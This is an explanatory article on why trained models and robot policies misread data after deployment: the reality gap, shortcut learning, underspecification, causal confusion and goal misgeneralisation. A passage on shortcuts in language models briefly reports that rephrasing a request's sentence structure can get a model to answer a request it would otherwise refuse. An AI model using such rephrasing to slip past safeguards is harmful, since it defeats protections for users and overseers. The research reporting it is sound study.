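# Can a trained model misread data once it is deployed? The gap between simulation and reality in robotics

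## What does it mean for a trained model to misread data after deployment?

A trained model can misread data after deployment, even when the data are accurate and the training succeeded. Misreading means applying a rule that fit the training data to new data that it does not fit. This can happen because the same camera image, cue or motor command can mean something different in a new setting. The clearest cases come from robotics. Many robots learn in a computer simulation and then work in the physical world, so engineers know when the setting changed and can measure the same robot in both.

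A household robot that puts away a frying pan can illustrate the terms used here. The robot is an arm with a camera, mounted on a wheeled base. The *state* is the actual condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including where the pan lies, what it weighs and how the arm's joints are bent. The robot can't access the state directly, so it relies on *observations*, the data from its sensors, such as images, distance readings and joint angles. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the *dynamics* are the way the state changes in response. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Some policies learn by copying demonstrations. Others learn by trial and error, using a *reward* defined by the designers, a number for each step that might rise as the pan gets closer to the cupboard. The *return* is the sum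 of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *Deployment* is the use of the trained policy in its intended setting, here somebody's kitchen.

A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the real world during training. *Physical AI* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes it as two models. The dynamics model, which includes masses and friction coefficients, computes the next state from the current state and the action. The observation model, which includes lighting and sensor noise, computes what the sensors would report in that state.

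Training in a simulator is safer than training on a real robot, because an untrained policy moves more or less at random, and a real arm moving that way can break things or hurt someone. It is also faster. When the company Figure taught its humanoid robot to walk, it obtained "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*. Real recordings, by contrast, are scarce. The same article puts the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks at only 3,500 hours, and *MolmoB0T* (2026), a project that trains robots on simulated data alone, notes that each real demonstration takes money and human effort.

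### Three ways the meaning of data can change

The same physical state can produce different sensor readings in simulation and in reality. For example, the pan-carrying robot might have a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. In the simulator, a missing reading might always have meant open space beyond the camera's range. But real depth cameras also lose readings on shiny surfaces, even when they are working normally. A steel pan then appears as a hole in the depth image, and a policy that learned to treat holes as free space will drive the gripper into the pan.

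What a policy needs from an observation *o* is some idea of the state *s* behind it, and Bayes' rule says what that depends on:

$$p(s \mid o) \propto p(o \mid s)\, p(s)$$

The left side is the probability of each state given the observation, which is a fair definition of what the observation means. It changes if the sensor responds differently to the same state or if some states become more common. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where both happen and the readings still look normal. An agent starts on either the left or the right. At first it starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera is accurate. Later it starts there only 30% of the time, and the camera swaps left and right. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, but that reading always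 means left in the first period and right in the second. A monitor that looked only for unusual images would find nothing, at least until the agent moved and the picture shifted the wrong way.

Two features that occurred together in training can also occur separately after deployment. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that identifies objects partly by their background. Cooking items usually appear in kitchens, so the background helps the robot identify them, but not when somebody leaves a pan on the sofa. The kitchen background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being what makes it right.

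The third kind of change is in the effects of actions. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) tested a policy that pushes and turns a cube towards a goal. It succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes and reached 19 of 25 goals on a real robot. The main difference the researchers saw was in the dynamics. The same actions turned the real cube too far, or not far enough. The policy usually recovered by trying a slightly different push, but this took time, and real episodes averaged 78 control steps, compared with 26 in simulation. The real dynamics also changed during the trials, because the polystyrene cube lost its sharp corners and the policy tends to pivot the cube on a corner.

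All of these are forms of *distribution shift*, the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Wibowo and colleagues locate the difference by writing one step of a robot's interaction with the world as a product of probabilities:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here *a* is the action, *s′* the next state and *r* the reward. From left to right, the factors give the chance of being in a state, of the sensors reporting *o* in that state, of the policy choosing *a*, of the world moving to *s′*, and of the reward that follows. A shift means that the process behind at least one factor has changed. The shiny pan changes *p(o | s)*. The pan on the sofa changes *p(s)* at the start of an attempt, because the robot now faces room layouts that were not in its training. The cube changes *p(s′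 | s, a)*. The policy and reward factors can also change. Compressing a network to fit a robot's onboard computer may alter the actions it picks, and a simulator may reward the wrong thing. *Physical AI* gives the example of an inserted part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

Data can change without a shift in the process that produces them. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the observations differ at every step, but the dynamics stay the same. The dynamics shift if the obstacles start moving at random instead.

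Not every shift produces a misreading. It depends on which rule the policy learned as well as on what changed in the world. Sinha and colleagues separate *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the relation between input and right answer stays the same, from *concept shift*, where the process that generates the data changes in a more basic way. A delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images faces covariate shift when it flies at night. A drone with slowly wearing motors faces concept shift, because its learned model of how it responds to commands becomes steadily less accurate. Misreading sounds like concept shift, and with the worn motors it is, but the sofa example is harder to classify. The right answer for the whole image is still "pan", so the example could reasonably count as covariate shift. But a policy that relies on the background uses a narrower relation,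 from background to object, and that relation no longer holds. A policy that relied on the pan's shape would work as before.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

When a robot moves from a simulator to a kitchen, the difference between the two environments has a name of its own, the *reality gap*. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes it as distribution shift in observations and in dynamics together. The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, gives each part a formula:

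$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

*G*<sub>dyn</sub> is the dynamics gap and *G*<sub>perc</sub> is the perception gap. *T*<sub>sim</sub>(· | *s*, *a*) is the simulator's probability distribution over next states when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and *T*<sub>real</sub> is the corresponding distribution in the physical world. *O*<sub>sim</sub> and *O*<sub>real</sub> are the distributions of sensor readings in each. *D* measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. 𝔼 is an average over states and actions from the real environment *M<sub>r</sub>* in the dynamics formula, and over real states *S<sub>r</sub>*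 in the perception formula. The dynamics gap therefore compares what the simulator predicts will happen next with what does happen, averaged over many situations from the real kitchen.

The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy, written π. It compares the return that the policy can expect in the simulated environment *M<sub>s</sub>* and in the real one:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|$$

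*J* is the expected return in an environment *M*, *t* counts the steps up to the last one, *H*, and *R* is the reward for taking action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards. Experimenters often report success rates instead of returns. Measured by success rate, the cube-pushing policy has a performance gap of about 23 percentage points, though it would look much worse on a measure that counted time.

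Aljalbout and colleagues treat the performance gap as the one that matters in practice, and say the aim of transfer is to make it small. Taken literally, this aim is too lenient. A policy that fails every time in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the success rate in reality.

The two gaps can differ in size. A simulated kitchen may have the wrong tiles, the wrong light and slightly wrong friction, but none of this matters if the right action stays the same or if the policy can correct itself along the way. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore call an exact replica of reality unnecessary as well as unachievable. An experiment in *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (Dai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that aiming for an exact replica can even be counterproductive. The researchers trained policies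 to open the door of an IKEA cabinet. One policy practised on a *digital twin*, a virtual model of that cabinet. Another practised on *digital cousins*, different virtual cabinets with a similar layout of handles and doors. None of the policies received further training on the real cabinet.

| Training scenes | Success in simulation (50 trials) | Success on the real cabinet (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
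| Twin only | 100% | 25% |
| Twin, with position and size varied more widely | 70% | 55% |
| Twin and cousins | 92% | 95% |
| Cousins only | 94% | 90% |

The twin policy has a performance gap of 75 points and the cousin policy a gap of 4. Dai and colleagues suspect that the wider range of cabinets taught the cousin policy to cope with errors in the virtual models and in the robot's sensing. Nobody computed *G*<sub>dyn</sub> or *G*<sub>perc</sub> for these scenes, so the claim that the cousins lie further from reality rests on how the researchers chose them. The result also comes from one task on one cabinet. Still, the twin policy succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the cousin policy in 18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to luck.

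Conversely, a small difference between simulation and reality can cause a large drop in performance. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a robot model called GR00T N1.7 put an object into a plastic bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the real bin's weight: it was far lighter than the simulated one and slid away easily. Nine episodes is a very small sample. The simulation also showed many of the larger objects at 70 to 90% of their true size, so the bin's weight was not the only difference.

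Small errors in a simulator can compound into a large error in the predicted return. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) considers a world with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward and that the policy can't leave. Suppose the policy stays in the rewarding state forever in the simulator, but in reality has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the simulated return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so an error of 1% in the simulated transitions makes the predicted return about twice the real one.

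Lobel and Parr prove that this is as bad as it can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, and if the simulator misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of the next state, then

$$G_{\text{perf}} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and the two-state world reaches this limit exactly. The bound is a ceiling, so it leaves room for policies that lose nothing at all. It also uses the *largest* error in any state, whereas *G*<sub>dyn</sub> is an average. A simulator could be faithful for the whole of the arm's journey across the kitchen and wrong only at the instant the fingers touch the pan. Its average error would be tiny, and the robot would drop the pan.

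### Failures that resemble misreading

A robot can also fail in deployment for reasons other than misreading data. In a sensor failure, the data themselves are bad, for example because grease covers the lens or a joint sensor sticks at one value. Wibowo and colleagues don't treat this as a separate category, since they count noise and corruption as shifts in the observation mechanism, alongside any other change in how a state produces a reading. The distinction is still useful because cleaning or replacing the part fixes a sensor failure, while no repair will help a working depth camera that loses readings on polished steel. Hardware faults can also make test results harder to interpret. In *MolmoB0T*'s real-world test of a door-opening policy, the robot grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2, but hardware faults interrupted the trials, so the score alone doesn't show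 how much of the failure was due to the policy.

A deliberate attack may exploit the same weakness that causes an ordinary misreading. Someone who knew that the robot relied on the background to identify objects could fool it on purpose. An attacker looks for the input that does the most damage and will look for another once engineers fix the first, but an ordinary misreading can happen without anyone intending it, as when someone leaves a pan on a sofa.

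A policy can also fail because it never learned the task well enough to have a rule that could stop holding. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the training and deployment data come from the same distribution, because it saw too few of those inputs in training. Testing the policy in new scenes from the kind of simulation it trained in shows whether it lacks skill. In one simulated test, with houses and objects that were new to it, the main *MolmoB0T* policy picked up objects in 93.5% of episodes. When the task was to put one object next to another, the object ended up in the right place in only 20.2% of episodes. Both tests ran entirely in simulation, so the reality gap did not contribute to the difference.

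## How can a model learn the wrong rule from correct data?

A policy can pass every test in its training environment and still have learned the wrong rule. Training adjusts a model until it gives good answers on the training examples, but many different rules can give equally good answers on those examples. This is called *underdetermination*. Which rule the model learns depends on details such as the network's design and the order of the examples, which may have little to do with what the designers wanted.

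Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures were all labelled correctly, but the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. The usual test, on examples held back from the same dataset, could not have exposed the problem, because position works on those examples too.

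### When the misleading cue is the better predictor

Position and shape were equally good predictors in the star pictures, but a misleading cue can also be a better predictor than the feature the designers intended. Suppose a household robot has to recognise cookware, and half of the objects in its training images are cookware. Judging by the background gives the right answer in 98% of the images, while judging by the object's shape, which the camera captures imperfectly, gives it in 95%. A model that uses only one of the two will make fewer errors with the background, 2 per 100 images instead of 5.

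Using both the background and the shape is no more accurate than using the background alone, if their errors are independent. The background is right 49 times for every time it is wrong, and the shape 19 times. When the two disagree, the odds favour the background by 49 to 19, so the best possible rule always gives the same answer as the background.

Now the robot moves to a home where people leave pans on sofas and books on the kitchen worktop, so the background indicates the right object only 50% of the time. The robot's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, though it would still have been 95% if the robot had relied on shape.

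| | Share of training images | Background right | Share of images in the new home | Background right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and shape agree | 93.2% | 99.9% | 50% | 95% |
| Background and shape disagree | 6.8% | 72% | 50% | 5% |

More images from the original source would change nothing, because 98% would still beat 95%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural, meaning that the best model for the training data has to use the misleading cue. One of their examples is a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photographs, so the ink predicted cancer. But when a clinic uses the network to help make the diagnosis, no one will have drawn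 the ink yet.

A network may even rely on a cue that predicts the answer less well than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how well a feature predicts the answer from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial datasets, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When they made the shortcut much stronger in the input, the networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear ones. Size had a similar effect in images. A standard image classifier relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a small square, although the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds fill most of a picture, so the cookware robot might well have used the background even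 if the background had been right less often than the shape.

In a well-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test a model that detects pneumonia (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Geirhos and colleagues report that the model did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. They explain that it had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the model could guess the disease fairly well from the hospital.

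### Shortcuts in larger models

Those networks were small by current standards, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many models trained on far more data still rely on shortcuts. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large pretrained pathology models on 99,392 tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by medical centre than by biological type. According to the review, a model may encode the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. But when the testers deliberately linked centres to diagnoses in the training data, easier access to such technical cues was associated with more errors.

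The review also describes an attempt to remove information about the hospital from one model's internal features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for identifying the hospital from those features fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the score for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The diagnosis therefore hardly depended on information about the hospital, at least in that model.

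General-purpose models have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 patterns in which a familiar but unreliable association points to the wrong answer. Even the best models often followed the association. Language models can also pick up cues from grammar. If training questions on one subject tend to share a sentence structure, a model can use the structure to identify the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models rely on such cues, and that changing a request's sentence structure can get a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. The study did not cover reasoning models, and it describes its results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because the training data for those models could not be confirmed.

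Errors of this kind are hard to catch by checking a model for signs of uncertainty. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations in language models' training data and found that these associations led to confident, consistent errors that common detectors missed and that persisted in larger models. The detectors probably missed them because many rely on low confidence or on answers that change between attempts, while a shortcut gives the same wrong answer each time. The models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the problem could be larger or smaller today.

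### When models tie on the usual test

D'Amour and colleagues noticed that two models with the same training often go wrong in different ways, whereas in a structural failure they should go wrong in the same way. They attribute these differences to *underspecification*, meaning that the training process can return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

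They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. If *I* is the number of infected people, *S* the number still susceptible and *N* the population, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S/N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal that difference and nothing more. A growth rate of 0.25 per day fits β = 0.5 with *D* = 4 days, and it fits β = 0.3 with *D* = 20 days equally well. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 53%. The data are accurate and the equation is the right one, yet the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

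Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model with much more pretraining averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied about nine times as much on them as on the ordinary ones.

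A speech-recognition experiment shows the same pattern in a recent model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a language model that transcribes speech six times, starting from identical weights but using a different random seed each time. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the audiobook collection used in training. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Three runs of a model four times as large differed by up to 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The researchers suspect that the order of the training examples caused most of the variation, though they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware did the calculations.

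This makes it risky to compare methods by training each one once. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that claims about medical imaging models need stronger evidence because two runs of the same method can differ significantly. When two rules tie, though, a model may be able to use the better one without losing accuracy. In the cookware example, by contrast, switching to shape loses 3 points of accuracy on the training data. Among the 50 image classifiers, an engineer could pick one that handles pixelated images better and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary ones, but would first have to test them on pixelated images.

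### When an effect looks like a cause

A policy that learns by copying demonstrations can mistake a consequence of an action for a reason to take it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts a while, a lit brake light in the recordings strongly predicts that the driver will still be braking in the next frame. The network learns to brake when the light is on, whereas a network without a view of the dashboard would have had to learn from what was on the road, such as a pedestrian. When the network drives on its own and approaches a pedestrian with the light off, it doesn't brake, so the light stays off.

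Here the policy itself causes the distribution shift. The car, road and camera work as they did in the recordings, but the network now chooses the actions, which changes what the brake light indicates. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's observations. In Pong, they printed it on the screen as a small number. The policy with the number was better at predicting demonstrations held back from training than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where one policy could see the car's recent path and an otherwise identical policy could not.

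| Policy | Error in predicting the human driver (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the human better but drove worse. The collision counts vary a lot, and the recent path might have hurt the driving for some other reason. The Pong result is clearer evidence because the number on the screen was the only difference.

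The policy needs to learn *p(A | do(X))*, which is how likely the expert would be to take action *A* if somebody set the observation *X* by hand. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make a driver brake. Recordings alone can't generally show which inputs cause the expert's actions, so de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that involves experiments. They train one network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> policies for *n* inputs. They then choose which inputs to ignore, either by letting some of these policies act and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree.

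### When the skill survives and the target changes

A model that learns by trial and error can also learn the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

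This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. A policy keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. This differs from a failure of skill, where the agent would have got stuck or died, and from a badly designed reward. The reward for the coin was what the designers intended, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels.

The substitute goal can be hard to identify. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimate was still highest just before it, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. So the actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization*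 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by behaviour alone, so a policy can meet the definition without representing any goal internally.

A policy that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second player always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced that player with one that took a wrong route, the agent still followed and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

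They found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### Does more varied data cure the problem?

The obvious remedy, training on more varied data, often helps. Sinha and colleagues note that the largest improvements in new settings often come from training larger models on larger and more diverse datasets. But variety helps with a particular shortcut only if enough examples break the link between the misleading cue and the right answer.

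In the cookware example, suppose a share *q* of the training images comes from homes where the background gives the right answer half the time. The background's overall accuracy is then 0.98 − 0.48*q*, which drops below the shape's 95% once *q* exceeds 6.25%. If only 5% of the images come from such homes, the best rule still follows the background.

A program generated CoinRun's training levels with many different layouts, and the agent coped with new ones. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent learned nothing about coins in other places. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

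Adding more data of the same kind can help less than adding variety. On artificial data, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that making the training environments more varied raised performance from 0.20 to 1.00, while using ten times as many samples brought diminishing returns once the environments were diverse. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that robot datasets assembled from separate, internally uniform parts encourage shortcuts.

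The results of the speech experiment are less clear. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequal the error rates were between groups of speakers. This inequality varied more between random seeds when they increased the data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech. It varied less when they increased the data to 960 hours, but the recordings also became more diverse, so they could not separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

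Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their three tasks, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. They varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. Mice trained on mazes drawn at random from a fixed mixture, a method called *domain randomisation*, headed for the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A second task needed a similar share, and the third about 1%.

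A model can learn the wrong rule partly because training can stop short of the best possible return. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the mazes has the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other mazes, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, it can stop at this one when α ≤ ε.

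The researchers' alternative is to choose training mazes by *regret*, which measures how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return in a maze θ:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi)$$

A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that picks high-regret mazes therefore shows the mouse many more of the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method can't produce goal misgeneralisation, whatever mixture of the available mazes the mouse meets later. In practice, all the regret-based versions learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the mazes had it away from the corner. But the strongest version calculated the exact best possible return in each maze, which would be hard for a kitchen. In a more complex task with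 keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best return did worse than domain randomisation.

When engineers already know the shortcut, they can make examples in which it fails. *RoentMod* adds signs of a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Radiologists found the results realistic 93% of the time. *RoentMod* showed that X-ray models were using signs of one disease as a shortcut to another, and that training on the edited images removed this shortcut.

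Such training can lower a model's overall performance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, fine-tuning on artificial examples did so, even though it helped models with misleading patterns they had not seen before. One possible reason, as in the cookware example, is that a model that stops using the background loses accuracy wherever the background is still reliable.

Both approaches also need training cases in which following the cue does not lead to the goal, along with the right answer or reward for those cases. When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, a program that could only replay existing mazes had no useful maze to select. A program that edited mazes could still teach the mouse to find the cheese, as long as its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

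## Why do robots trained in simulation exploit the simulator's errors?

Roboticists worried about simulators long before robots learned with today's large neural networks. Brooks (1991), in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (published in 1992), thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". Brooks argued that a real robot's motion is very hard to simulate, and that real sensors give rough readings at best and quite often wrong ones.

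The warning was about artificial evolution, a form of trial and error. A computer starts with random policies, scores each one on the task, and makes new policies by combining and randomly changing those that scored well. This takes thousands of attempts, so researchers wanted to run it in simulation.

A policy can raise its score by doing the task better or by relying on something that is true only in the simulator, and the score doesn't show which. In the second case the policy *exploits* the simulator, though the word implies no intent, since training keeps whatever scores well. The policy learns to use actions that the simulator's errors make look better than they are, and to avoid actions that the errors make look worse. The errors therefore don't cancel out, and a trained policy tends to depend on the ones that raise its score.

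### How much noise should a simulator have?

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a careful simulator with the right amount of random error could avoid the failures that Brooks expected. They used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure light. The researchers fitted the simulator's equations to measurements they took from the real robot.

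The policies were small neural networks, evolved for two tasks. One was to drive fast and straight around a square arena containing four cylinders, without hitting anything. The other was to drive towards a desk lamp. The researchers ran evolution at three levels of *noise*, the random error that the simulator adds to the sensors and motors. The levels were zero, the level they had observed on the real robot, and double that.

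They did five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level, 30 in all. Each run started from 64 random networks and lasted 1,000 evaluations, each based on two trials of 20 simulated seconds. They then put the evolved networks on the real robot. They gave each network a mark out of 10 for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and another for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

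| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: quality | Obstacle avoidance: correspondence | Light seeking: quality | Light seeking: correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As observed | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Observed noise gave the best correspondence in both tasks. But the marks were subjective, and two of the three researchers had argued for simulating noise in earlier work. The marks for individual networks also overlapped, ranging in the light-seeking task from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 with observed noise. Across both tasks, the average was 5.9 without noise and 7.9 with observed noise. With ten runs in each condition, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so the effect is probably real if the marks are fair.

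One network from the noiseless simulator got around the arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. Without noise, the simulated robot reacted identically whenever it met the same situation, so it could circle the arena forever and score well. The real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees, so it couldn't settle into the loop. The network also ignored the sensors on one side, so the robot hit objects.

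The other network came from the simulator with double noise, and it needed that noise to move the robot forwards. It used one light sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel, which turned the robot towards the lamp. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors were only just lit. The network sorted readings into bands, and the lowest band gave the wheels no forward push. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally lifted both readings out of the lowest band, and the robot advanced. On the real robot, the two readings were never high enough at the same time. The robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The researchers gave this network 7 for behaviour in simulation and 2 for correspondence, the lowest correspondence mark in the experiment.

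Simulating too little noise or too much can therefore introduce errors that a robot learns to exploit. The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. In *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, Meeden (1998) found that the readings of some groups of sensors vary together, and that policies transferred better when the simulator included this correlation.

### Which parts of a simulator can a policy rely on?

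The 1995 experiment suggested that noise in a simulator should match noise in reality, but no simulator can match every aspect of reality. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a way to transfer policies from a crude simulator to a real robot. The method starts by dividing the simulator into two kinds of aspects. The *base-set aspects* model real interactions that the robot needs for the task, such as how its wheels respond to commands. The *implementation aspects* have no basis in reality and come only from how the simulator is programmed.

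Suppose a sensor pointed at a dark wall returns some value from 0 to 13, depending on the lighting. The range is a fact about the real robot, so it belongs to the base set. If the programmer makes the simulated sensor return 7 every time, the choice of 7 is an implementation aspect. A policy that recognises walls by looking for exactly 7 will work in the simulator but fail on the real robot.

Jakobi gives two conditions that together are enough for a policy to transfer:

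- The policy must be *base-set exclusive*, meaning that it relies only on the base-set aspects.
- The policy must be *base-set robust*, meaning that it still works when the real interactions differ somewhat from the simulated ones.

To meet the first condition, the designer randomly varies every implementation aspect between trials, by enough that no policy can score reliably by relying on any of them. To meet the second, the designer also varies the base-set aspects, but only by about as much as the simulator might be wrong about them.

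The changes have to come between trials because a policy can learn to rely on noise within a trial. The light seeker met double noise in every trial, so it could always rely on the noise to push it. Suppose a policy like this scores 90 in noisy trials and 10 in quiet ones, while a second policy scores 70 in both. Evolution favours the first policy if every trial is noisy, but if half of the trials are quiet, that policy averages only 50 and evolution favours the second. Jakobi still adds realistic noise within each trial, because real sensors are noisy, but varies its level between trials.

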